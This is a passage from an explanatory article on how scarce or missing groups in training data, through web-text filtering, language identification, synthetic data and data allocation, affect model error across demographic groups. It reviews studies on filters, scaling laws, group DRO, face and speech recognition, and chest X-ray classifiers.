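An unrecorded attribute can make other missing data harder to repair. If a hospital doesn't record group membership, analysts can't compare patients within a group, and may be unable to correct gaps they could otherwise have corrected.

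Sometimes another institution has recorded the missing outcome. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict complications within 30 days but has no information on patients who went elsewhere for later care. Linking the two sets of records would recover those outcomes, and recovering a small share may be enough to remove much of the uncertainty. In the experiment with hidden loans, recovering a well-chosen 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty they caused, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random.

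### Word lists and quality filters

Raw web text is full of menus, spam and pornography, so developers filter it heavily. The April 2019 snapshot used to build C4 contained 1.1 billion English documents, and filtering left 365 million. One of the last filters deleted every page containing a word from a blocklist originally written to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had not been filtered with the blocklist. They used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets and census data to assign each document to its most likely dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

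Much of what the list removed was not pornography. In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters dealt with medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with deletion than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the pages in that small sample were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove.

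Most of the shortage of African American English arises before the blocklist is applied. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same classifier on 12 open datasets. In C4, the dialect made up 0.11% of documents before the blocklist and 0.07% after it. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself or from earlier filters, such as C4's requirement that language-detection software assign a page at least a 99% probability of being English.

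Newer datasets are no better on the whole:

| Dataset | Documents in African American English |
|---|---|
| C4 (2020) | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb (2023) | 0.12% |
| RedPajama (2023) | 0.007% |
| Dolma (2024) | 0.12% |
| FineWeb (2024) | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama-v2 (2024) | 0.18% |

RedPajama-v2 has the highest share and relatively little filtering. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has the lowest.

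The counts are rough. Three native speakers of the dialect checked C4 documents that the classifier had flagged and found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. Surprisingly, the share was lowest among the documents it was most confident about. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The dialect's true shares could therefore be even lower than estimated, though the classifier was built for tweets and presumably misses some genuine examples too.

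Many developers now also use a trained model to score the quality of each page. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter described for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The filter is trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and it gives high scores to text that resembles the first group. The researchers then ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

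Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got slightly higher scores. With the other factors held constant, scores were one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. They were about 7 points higher in entirely urban counties than in entirely rural ones. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic made a much larger difference. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

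Gururangan and colleagues found no difference between the filter's scores for reliable and unreliable news sites, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. These results weaken one possible defence of the filter's preference for richer areas, that it selects better writing in some other sense.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 more filters, for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. I'd treat this number with some caution because the test used web pages that the classifier had assigned to the dialect with at least 80% confidence, and in C4 the native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of such pages. Some of the filters may have been removing pages that weren't in the dialect, such as lists of rappers. In a second test, on text from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters were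 more likely to keep transcripts of natural speech than song lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are scarce online, which again suggests that the choice of source matters more than the filter.

### Small categories merged into larger ones

People who prepare datasets often merge small categories into "other" because each has too few members to analyse. Anyone who receives only the merged version can't separate them again. One of the four categories in the C4 audit's classifier was "other", which was intended to capture Asian-aligned English. The blocklist removed 7.2% of the documents in this category. Even at that rate, a dialect that made up 5% of the category could have lost every document.

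Language identification also drops groups from training data, though by accident. Before anyone can build a dataset, software has to label each web page with a language, and it can only use the labels it has. Penedo and colleagues explain that text in an unlisted language either disappears or is labelled as another language. The identifier for mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, covered 107 languages, while the one for FineWeb2 covers 1,880. Dialects can be mislabelled too. In one case, a classifier labelled a passage of Hawaiian Creole as African American English.

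Even when language-identification software has a label for a small language, most of the pages given that label can be in other languages. Tagalog, for example, makes up about 100 of every million pages. If the software wrongly labels one in a thousand of the other pages as Tagalog, it adds about 1,000 false pages to the 100 real ones, and 91% of the "Tagalog" collection is not Tagalog. Penedo and colleagues found contamination above 90% in some languages that have a much larger close relative. By their measure, about a third of the roughly 1,900 languages had more than 10% contamination.

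Filtering out pages mislabelled as being in a language can also remove pages that really are in it. Developers usually discard pages below a confidence threshold, which mC4 set at 70% for every language. For Swahili, Penedo and colleagues got the best model with a threshold of about 30%, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages. They also deleted pages that lacked any of a language's distinctive words. Some of the word lists, including those for English-based pidgins, were too short and strict, so the researchers kept pages without these words if the web address pointed to the language.

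Language identification is still an active problem. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a new test of language identifiers on web pages in 109 languages, and *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) describes the foundation's further work on languages overlooked in large datasets. Better labels can keep existing pages from being lost, but they can't increase how much people have written.

### Old datasets and synthetic copies

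The choices made in building one dataset can affect later ones. To train GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least three people had voted for. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Other developers later built an open copy of the collection, in which 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents. Gururangan and colleagues used that copy for a third of their filter's examples of good writing, following OpenAI's description of its own filter. The preferences of a mostly young and mostly male group of users therefore helped define quality for pages that had never been discussed on Reddit.

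C4 has also been reused in some of the later datasets that Deas and colleagues examined, so those datasets include text the blocklist had already filtered. C4 contains nothing from anyone who first went online after April 2019.

Synthetic data, which a model generates in imitation of real data, can lose rare cases by chance alone. Suppose that 5 people in a dataset of 1,000 belong to a small group, and a generator that has learned the proportions perfectly produces 1,000 new records. The chance that none of them comes from the group is

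(1 − 0.005)^1000 ≈ 0.7%

This is a small risk, but a second generator trained only on the new records starts from however many group members they contain, perhaps 3 or 8. If that number reaches zero, it stays there, because the next generator has no records of the group to learn from. The probability that the group has vanished is about 21% after five rounds and about 42% after ten. A real generator that overproduces typical records would lose the group faster. Keeping the original records in every round prevents the permanent loss.

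Generated text can also make a group look better represented than it is. The native speakers found features of African American English in some C4 documents, but they thought 51% of these were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those (70%) did not seem to have a human author, and the rest included social media advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

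## How too few examples of a group turn into higher error

Underrepresentation can raise a model's error on a group in two ways. The model may have too few examples to learn patterns specific to the group, or it may apply one rule to everyone and fit that rule to the majority. More examples from the group help with the first problem but may do nothing about the second.

### Learning what is particular to a group

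Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict how long patients will stay. Each extra year of age lengthens a stay by the same amount in two groups, but patients in one group stay a day longer at every age. Records from both groups help the model learn the effects of age and other features, but only a group's own records help it learn that group's starting level.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out the error for models of this kind:

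expected squared error for the group ≈ s² × (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n)

Here s² is the variance of the random variation that no model could predict, n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number of examples, and d is the number of shared features. The 1/n_g appears because, once the model has learned the shared effects, it estimates the group's level by averaging n_g noisy records, and that average has variance s²/n_g.

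A group's error is therefore 10% too high with 10 records, 1% too high with 100, and 0.1% too high with 1,000. The excess error is small because the model has to learn only one number specific to the group. If the effects of 20 features also differed by group, the error would be more than 20% too high with 100 records.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the difference in error between two groups into bias, variance and noise. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the model learned from a different sample. It tends to be higher for a small group, and more examples can reduce it. Noise remains however many examples are added, because the recorded features don't fully determine the outcome. When borrowers have thin credit files, for example, a lender needs new facts about each borrower rather than more borrowers with thin files.

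### One rule fitted to the majority

Suppose a blood test signals a disease above 10 in the majority and above 7 in the minority, and 5% of each group's results fall in each one-point band between 7 and 10. A model without a group field has to use a single cutoff. Within that range, each point the cutoff is below 10 adds false alarms for 5% of the majority, and each point it is above 7 adds missed cases for 5% of the minority.

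| Cutoff | Minority error | Majority error | Average, minority 10% of data | Average, minority 40% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 15% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 15% | 0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |

A cutoff of 10 gives the lowest average error in both cases, so quadrupling the minority's share of the data doesn't move the cutoff, and every sick patient between 7 and 10 is still missed. If the shares stay the same, a million patients lead to the same cutoff as a thousand. The best cutoff jumps to 7 only when the minority supplies more than half the data, and then the majority gets all the errors. Real models seldom switch this abruptly, because results near a cutoff are usually ambiguous and most loss functions are smoother than a count of errors.

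*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), a revised version of Suresh and Guttag's paper, calls this problem aggregation bias. It gives the real example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways by ethnicity and gender.

If the clinic records group membership, the model can use two cutoffs and make no errors. But it then has to learn the minority's cutoff from minority patients alone, so if the group is very small, the model again has too little information. Rolf and colleagues saw signs of this in records of online students and in census data. Error for a group with very few examples tended to rise more steeply when the model could use demographic fields.

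### A formula for a group's error

To describe larger and messier models, Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as data grows:

group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

- σ² × n_g^(−p) is the error that only the group's own examples reduce. The constant σ² sets its size, and p sets how fast it falls. Doubling the group's examples cuts this term by half if p is 1, by 29% if p is 0.5, and by 1.4% if p is 0.02.
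- τ² × n^(−q) is the error that anybody's examples reduce, with τ² and q playing the same roles.
- δ is the error that remains however much data there is.

The hospital model roughly corresponds to p = q = 1. If group membership is unrelated to the outcome and the model reflects that, σ is zero and only the total number of examples matters. If the developer trains a separate model for each group, τ is zero because data from other groups does nothing to reduce a group's error.

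The formula describes error caused by a lack of information better than error caused by a rule fitted to the majority. In the blood test example, the minority's 15% error would count as part of δ, the supposedly permanent part, although a second cutoff would remove it. Rolf and colleagues warn that when a model suits the majority, their method might prescribe more data from a small group that instead needs a better model or better features.

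It also assumes that more data never hurts, whoever it comes from. But in the paper's own skin image data, leaving out one large study that contained only benign lesions improved results on the other studies.

### How much of the data a small group should supply

Anyone who can choose the allocation can use the formula to find the best one. Let γ be a group's share of the population and α its share of the training data, so that n_g = αn. The population's error is the average of the group errors, weighted by γ. The terms with τ and δ don't depend on the allocation, which leaves one quantity to minimise:

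sum over groups of γ × σ² × α^(−p)

Swapping an example from one group for an example from another helps as long as the second group gains more than the first loses. At the best allocation no such swap is left, so the marginal gain is equal everywhere:

p × γ × σ² × α^(−(p+1)) = the same number for every group

Solving for α gives the result:

α is proportional to (γ × σ²)^(1/(p+1))

Take a minority that makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as the majority. If p is 1, the exponent is one half, and the minority's share of the data should be

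√0.1 / (√0.1 + √0.9) = 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 25%

If p is 0.5, the exponent is two thirds and the answer is about 19%. As p approaches zero, the answer approaches 10%, the group's share of the population. The next table gives the part of the error that depends on the allocation when p is 1, in units of σ²/n.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority | Majority | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
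| 10% (proportional) | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% (best for the population) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% (equal numbers) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the minority's share of the training data from 10% to 25% cuts this part of its error by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%. Sampling equal numbers from each group gives exactly the same population average for this part of the error as a proportional sample, but a much lower value for the minority.

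When σ is equal across groups, the formula implies that even a developer who cares only about average error should give small groups more than their population share of the training data. The first few hundred examples from a small group reduce its error so much more than the next few hundred from the majority reduce the majority's that including them lowers the average. With four groups that make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, and p equal to 1, the best shares of the training data are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%.

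The advantage of oversampling the minority depends on each group's σ. If the two groups have equal σ², the best share of the sample for a 10% minority is 25%. If the minority's σ² is four times the majority's, its best share is 40%. If it is a ninth of the majority's, the best share is 10%, so a proportional sample is already ideal.

### Experiments on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas by training models on many subsets of five datasets, varying both the total size and each group's share. CIFAR-4 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, which are the two groups, and the model predicts whether the subject travels by air or land. ISIC contains images of skin lesions that may be cancerous. The other three datasets are tables or text: Goodreads book reviews, used to predict ratings; records of who earned a certificate in an online course; and Adult, a set of US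 census records used to predict income.

| Dataset | Group | p | Fall in the group-specific term when the group's data doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Animals | 0.47 | 28% |
| CIFAR-4 | Vehicles | 0.54 | 31% |
| ISIC | Patients 55 and over | 0.20 | 13% |
| ISIC | Patients under 55 | 0.13 | 9% |
| Goodreads | History | 0.074 | 5% |
| Goodreads | Fantasy | 0.020 | 1% |
| Online courses | Secondary education or less | 0.14 | 9% |
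| Online courses | More than secondary education | 0.068 | 5% |
| Adult | Women | 0.018 | 1% |
| Adult | Men | 0.21 | 14% |

Group-specific data mattered most in CIFAR-4, where the total number of pictures had almost no separate effect on error. But this is weak evidence about people, because a horse and a car have much less in common than two patients do. In the skin images, the error for older patients depended almost entirely on pictures of older patients, while younger patients also benefited from pictures of other patients. For women in the census records, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 5,000 would reduce the part of the error that depends on group-specific data by only about 7%.

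The small values of p apply only once a group has at least 50 examples in the census and course records, 200 in ISIC, 500 in CIFAR-4 and 2,500 in Goodreads. The fits left out smaller samples, so they are not evidence that a group can be missing altogether. In another experiment the researchers fixed the total number of examples and varied each group's share. Error for the whole population rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the CIFAR-4 pictures, and when older patients accounted for less than 20% of the skin images. Between such extremes the population's error stayed fairly flat, even where each group's error changed a lot. A developer can therefore often improve results for one group without raising the average error much.

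The estimates of p are unreliable. The census model in the table was not given sex or the "husband" and "wife" categories. Restoring those fields raised p for women from 0.018 to 0.14. For less educated students, removing the demographic fields raised p from 0.14 to 1.0. Quite different sets of constants also fit the same results about equally well. Alloula and colleagues had the same problem when they tried fitting power laws to their own image and text data, so they used straight lines instead.

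This instability matters when someone uses the formula to plan a dataset. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with Goodreads by fitting the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then choosing the allocation that should minimise the error of whichever genre did worse. On average, this allocation lowered the worse genre's error compared with both proportional and equal shares, without raising the overall error.

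However, the individual recommendations varied widely. For a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, ten different pilot samples led to recommended shares for history between 0.02% and 4%. For 40,000 reviews, the recommendations ranged from 0.002%, which is less than one review, to 82%. The best share at that size turned out to be about 7%. A pilot sample can show that one group needs more data than another, but it is a poor basis for an exact quota, especially when the final dataset will be much larger.

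The best allocation may also change as a dataset grows. The derivation above gives an allocation that doesn't depend on n, but only because it assumes the same p for every group, and the fitted values of p often differ between groups. *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* (2026) tested four pairings of medical image models and tasks, and in all four the effect of the patient mix depended on how many labelled cases of disease the training set contained. In one set of images, the results for both models shifted in favour of training on older patients alone as cases were added. In another, the results for the two models shifted in opposite directions. Adding cases also changed the size of the training set and the rate of disease in it, so the cause of these shifts is unclear.

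### Giving a small group more weight

A developer who can't collect more data can give more weight to the group's existing examples. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by γ/α, its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the data. If a group makes up 10% of the population but 1% of 10,000 records, each of its 100 records counts ten times. The weighted loss then matches the population loss on average, but one unusual record among the 100 can distort the model.

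Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) ignores population shares and minimises the loss of the worst group:

choose the model that minimises max(loss for group 1, loss for group 2, …)

Sagawa and colleagues change each group's weight during training. The algorithm draws an example, raises its group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss on that example, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model on that example, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups with high losses gain influence until the model improves on them. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

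In the blood test example, group DRO would choose a cutoff of 8.5, which gives both groups an error of 7.5%. Importance weighting can't single out that cutoff. With equal total weight on the two groups, every cutoff from 7 to 10 has the same average error, and with any other weights the best cutoff is 7 or 10. But if the minority is 10% of the population, choosing 8.5 raises the overall error from 1.5% to 7.5%, whereas recording the group and using a separate cutoff for each would reduce it to zero.

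Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. Their groups combine a label with another attribute, such as blond men, and a standard model does badly on the combinations that break the usual pattern. Here is the worst-group accuracy after tuning each method:

| Task | Standard training | Equal weight per group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
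| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points under group DRO. All three methods used the same pictures of blond men, so a shortage of those pictures was not the main reason the standard model did poorly.

These gains required regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Without it, a large network can classify nearly every training picture correctly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. With the usual settings, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on hair colour was therefore 41.1%, the same as standard training's. Even with strong regularisation, the model overfitted small groups more. In the bird task, accuracy on the smallest group, which had 56 training examples,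 was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. The researchers then added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned, and worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Rolf and colleagues found that a well-chosen allocation of training data between groups helped more than either importance weighting or group DRO. The two methods helped most when one group supplied very little of the training set, and the benefit shrank as the allocation approached its best value. Importance weighting had little effect on the census and course records and made the Goodreads predictions worse. Group DRO reduced group errors more than weighting did, and sometimes lowered the population's error too, but the researchers tried it only on the two image datasets because the algorithm does not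 suit the models they used for the others.

Group DRO can also concentrate on the wrong group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that if one group's labels are much noisier than the rest, the model may fit the noise. Alloula and colleagues likewise found that some groups with poor results hardly improved when those groups made up more of the data. They attribute this to how little the underlying model distinguishes between groups. One safeguard is to limit how far the weights move. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal, and *CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts group DRO to speech recognition in several languages.

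### Groups in large models

The same split between a group's own data and everyone else's appears in language models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They predict the loss for a language from its effective data:

effective data = text in the language + (weight × text in each of three other languages) + (weight × all remaining text)

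A version that counted only the language's own text explained 70% of the variation in loss, and also counting the other languages' text raised this to 98%. Languages helped each other most when they shared a script or a family, and English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30. Some languages benefited little from the others. For example, Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language in the comparison.

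Repeating scarce text is a limited substitute for collecting more. In the same formula, each further pass over the same text counts for less, and the curves for Hindi and Swahili showed diminishing returns after many repetitions. Sharing a model with other languages helps small languages. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer could serve four times as many languages without loss of quality by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less per language.

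Larger models do not necessarily close the gaps between groups. Held, Hall and colleagues (*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 2025) trained 255 models on three datasets and measured how well they predicted written English from different countries. Predictions improved for every country. As computing power grew, the gap with American English narrowed for Canada, stayed roughly level for Singapore, and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. On one dataset, Nigeria and Singapore started within a point of each other, but the largest models predicted Nigerian English about 5% worse than American English and Singaporean English about 2% worse.

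Across ten varieties of English, error tended to fall faster as models grew where more English speakers were online (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). Held and colleagues take this as evidence that a group's share of the data affects how fast its error falls, but the evidence is indirect because they used the number of internet users as a stand-in for the amount of training text from each country. When they gave a small model more text without making it larger, all varieties improved together and the gaps stayed the same. The gaps therefore changed because the models were larger rather than because they had more examples, and even the largest models were tiny by current standards.

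Other evidence suggests that more data can narrow some gaps. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) increased the training set of models that link pictures and text from 10 billion to 100 billion examples. Performance improved more for languages with little data than for those with a lot. Differences in accuracy between income levels and between world regions shrank, but the models' tendency to associate pictures with men rather than women did not.

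The gaps remain in newer models. *DEPART* (2026) found that scores are still lower for languages that are less well represented on the web, and that models rank languages similarly. Within English, *DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models could identify the dialect of a conversation. Short conversations often fit several dialects, so a model that guesses the most common one does well on them without recognising any dialect features, much like the clinic's single cutoff. Larger models did better overall but still tended to guess the most common dialect. Claude Opus 4.1, a large model from 2025, identified Canadian English correctly 33% of the time and labelled it American 31% of the time.

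## How much of the bias missing groups explain

When a model does badly on some group of people, the usual explanation is that its training data contained too few of them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The group is scarce in the training data.
2. The patterns that predict the outcome are different for the group.
3. What the model learned from everyone else does not carry over.
4. The model therefore makes more errors on the group, and adding data from the group will fix this.

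A group can be scarce in the training data without that scarcity causing a model's errors on it. The group may fit the same rule as everyone else, like Black applicants at a bank where income predicts repayment in the same way for all applicants. It may follow a different rule that the model can learn from a few hundred examples. Or the errors may come from something else, such as bad photographs or wrong labels, in which case more data of the same kind won't help much. Most of the famous studies only compare a finished model's errors between groups, which cannot distinguish these possibilities.

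### Faces

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for telling men's faces from women's. It made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that all three companies had released new versions with much lower error on darker-skinned women. This improvement is consistent with the argument that missing groups cause bias, but the researchers had no access to the companies' training data, so neither study shows how much of it came from new pictures and how much from other changes.

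Face recognition is a different task, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported that most of the algorithms it tested worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Large differences remain in more recent software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports that an algorithm from March 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65, compared with about 1 in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35.

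Training data probably accounts for some of the bias. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists too few training images of a group as one possible cause of a high false match rate. NIST's 2019 study found higher false match rates for East Asian faces, but Grother points out that some algorithms developed in China have low rates on Chinese faces. Their developers presumably train on more Chinese faces, but NIST can't check this because it tests algorithms as black boxes.

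Other differences are harder to attribute to scarcity. False match rates also tend to be higher for women, who are about half of most populations, though not of every photo collection. False non-matches, where the system fails to match two photographs of the same person, depend heavily on picture quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for very tall or short people will cause more of them. Some groups are also harder to recognise. Teenagers' faces change quickly, so one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men it searched for when their only photograph on file was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

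### Speech

Speech recognition gives better evidence that a group's patterns differ. Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognisers on more than 2,000 matched utterances, and the word error rate (roughly, the share of words a system gets wrong) was about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026) explain in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that the gap was just as large on identical phrases. The main problem was therefore in how the systems interpreted sounds, much less in vocabulary or grammar.

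Mojarad and Tang studied two regular features of African American English. Speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster ("tes'" for "test") and can leave out "is" or "are" ("she happy"). Across 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers, a missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while a dropped consonant mostly affected recognition of that word. The two effects added together, but neither made the other worse. Some of the dialect's grammatical features, such as "ain't", are also rare in the recordings that developers commonly use to train and test speech recognisers, so the first two steps of the argument seem to hold here.

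There is less support for the claim that more data will fix the problem. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two dialect features did not consistently shrink. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with whichever other accent had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (southern British versus Irish English) to 26 (American versus Vietnamese English).

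These gaps shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those two, the newest system's gap was back at the historical average. Progress was also erratic for some accents. Meta's MMS, a 2023 system meant to cover many more languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier system on English spoken with a Nkore accent from Uganda. Since Metzger and colleagues picked the worst of up to 22 accents, a typical accent will have a smaller gap than these.

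These results are evidence against the idea that more data of any kind will close the gap, but they are weaker evidence about data from the group itself. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of speech, but a dataset that large can still contain little Vietnamese English, and Metzger and colleagues did not measure how much of each accent was in the systems' training data. Mojarad and Tang cite a more direct test, in which researchers balanced Irish training data across dialects and the recogniser still worked better for some dialects than for others. In Dutch and Mandarin, differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gaps between groups of speakers.

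### Men and women in chest X-rays

A proper way to test whether missing groups cause bias is to train the same kind of model on different mixes of people. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues varied the proportions of men and women in a training set of chest X-rays and found that models did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. This is much stronger evidence than an audit of finished products, because the researchers changed the mix themselves.

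Later experiments found smaller effects or none. Alloula and colleagues cite two studies of medical images, from 2023 and 2025, in which models' performance on images of women sometimes stayed the same or fell as women's share of the training set rose. In their own chest X-ray experiments, accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher for a sex that supplied all the additional training data than for one that supplied none.

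Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman from a model's chest X-ray training data. The share of women's diseases that the model detected fell from 44% to 39%, while the share for men fell from 46% to 45%. Some of the fall among women may be due to the smaller dataset, because removing the women cut the number of patients by nearly half.

The choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. Ceccon and colleagues used a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, so some people appear many times. They kept one image per patient because earlier work suggested that this reduces bias. Together, the studies suggest that leaving one sex out of chest X-ray training data entirely does some harm, while an uneven mix often does very little.

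### Removing a group from the training data

The X-ray test was one of eight comparisons that Ceccon and colleagues made across seven public datasets. In each comparison, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but left the test data unchanged, so they could still measure how the model treated that group. In a second experiment, they kept the whole group and changed some of its positive labels to negative. A positive label means the better outcome for the person, such as a high income, a good credit rating or a correct diagnosis. They trained each model ten times.

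The table gives the average equal opportunity gap. The first six rows use logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features), and the two image datasets use neural networks.

| Data and disadvantaged group | Full data | Without 80% of the group | Without the group | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult), women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
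| Census income (Adult), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local crime rates, "Other" than white | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Employment (Folktables), "Other" than white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays (NIH), women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
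| Skin conditions, very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing the whole group raised the gap significantly only for women in the census records and in the chest X-rays. In most of the other data, a model trained on none of the group's members treated them about as well as one trained on all of them. In records of this kind, what a model learns from one group therefore often carries over to another.

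In the census results, deleting 80% of the women made almost no difference to the gap, but deleting the remaining 20% more than doubled it. One likely reason is that the records have separate categories for "husband" and "wife". A model trained only on men can learn that husbands tend to have high incomes, but it gives "wife" no weight because that category never appears in its training data. A modest number of women is enough for the model to learn a weight for "wife".

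The gap for unmarried people, by contrast, fell when they were absent from the training data. Only 7% of them had high incomes, compared with 45% of married people. A model that trains on both groups can learn to associate signs of being unmarried with a low income, and then miss many of the unmarried people who earn a lot. Without unmarried people in the data, it has less opportunity to learn this. Leaving them out raised the share of unmarried high earners that the model identified from 29% to 37%.

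These results provide little evidence about very small groups. Even after the 80% cut, the chest X-ray training set had roughly 2,300 women. That is plenty if a group differs from the rest by a single number, so the cut from 11,000 should not matter much. The same can't be assumed for a group of 30, but the chest X-ray and census income experiments tested nothing between thousands of people and none.

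The German credit experiment could easily have missed a real effect because the dataset is so small. The 80% cut did leave only about 30 people aged 25 or under in the training set. But the full dataset has just 1,000 applicants, and each test used a tenth of them, including about 19 from the younger group. About 11 of those 19 are good credit risks, so one changed decision moves the share of good risks approved in that group by 9 percentage points. As a result, the gap of 0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten runs.

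The result also depends on the measure. On the skin images, removing people with very dark skin had no significant effect on the equal opportunity gap, but it did change the gap in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases. Light skin went from a disadvantage of about 1 point to an advantage of about 3. Removing 20%, 80% or all of the group produced nearly the same change, but if scarcity was the cause, removing more people would probably have had a larger effect.

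### Wrong labels do more damage

Flipping labels had much larger effects. In the census records, labeling one in five high-earning women as low earners did as much harm as deleting every woman from the data. Labeling all high-earning women as low earners raised the gap to 0.55.

That last figure is more than twice the 0.21 for a missing group, but the two aren't a fair comparison of how much each problem matters. A model with every label flipped learns from thousands of records that no woman has a high income, an error no real dataset is likely to contain, whereas a model with no women in its data still learns from correct records of men. The 20% column is a better guide, and there the gap rose significantly in four of the eight comparisons, against two for complete removal. These experiments don't measure how often real labels are wrong by that much.

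The harm also depended on proxies. In the census data, features such as "wife" reveal a person's sex, so the model could apply what it learned from the false labels mainly to women. The reoffending data has weaker proxies for race, and there the false labels harmed both groups. When all of the African American defendants' positive labels were flipped, the model correctly identified 7% of those who did not reoffend, down from 68%. For white defendants, the figure fell from 85% to 22%. The gap between the groups barely changed because the model had become nearly useless for both. Another type of model had a gap of zero because it identified nobody in either group.

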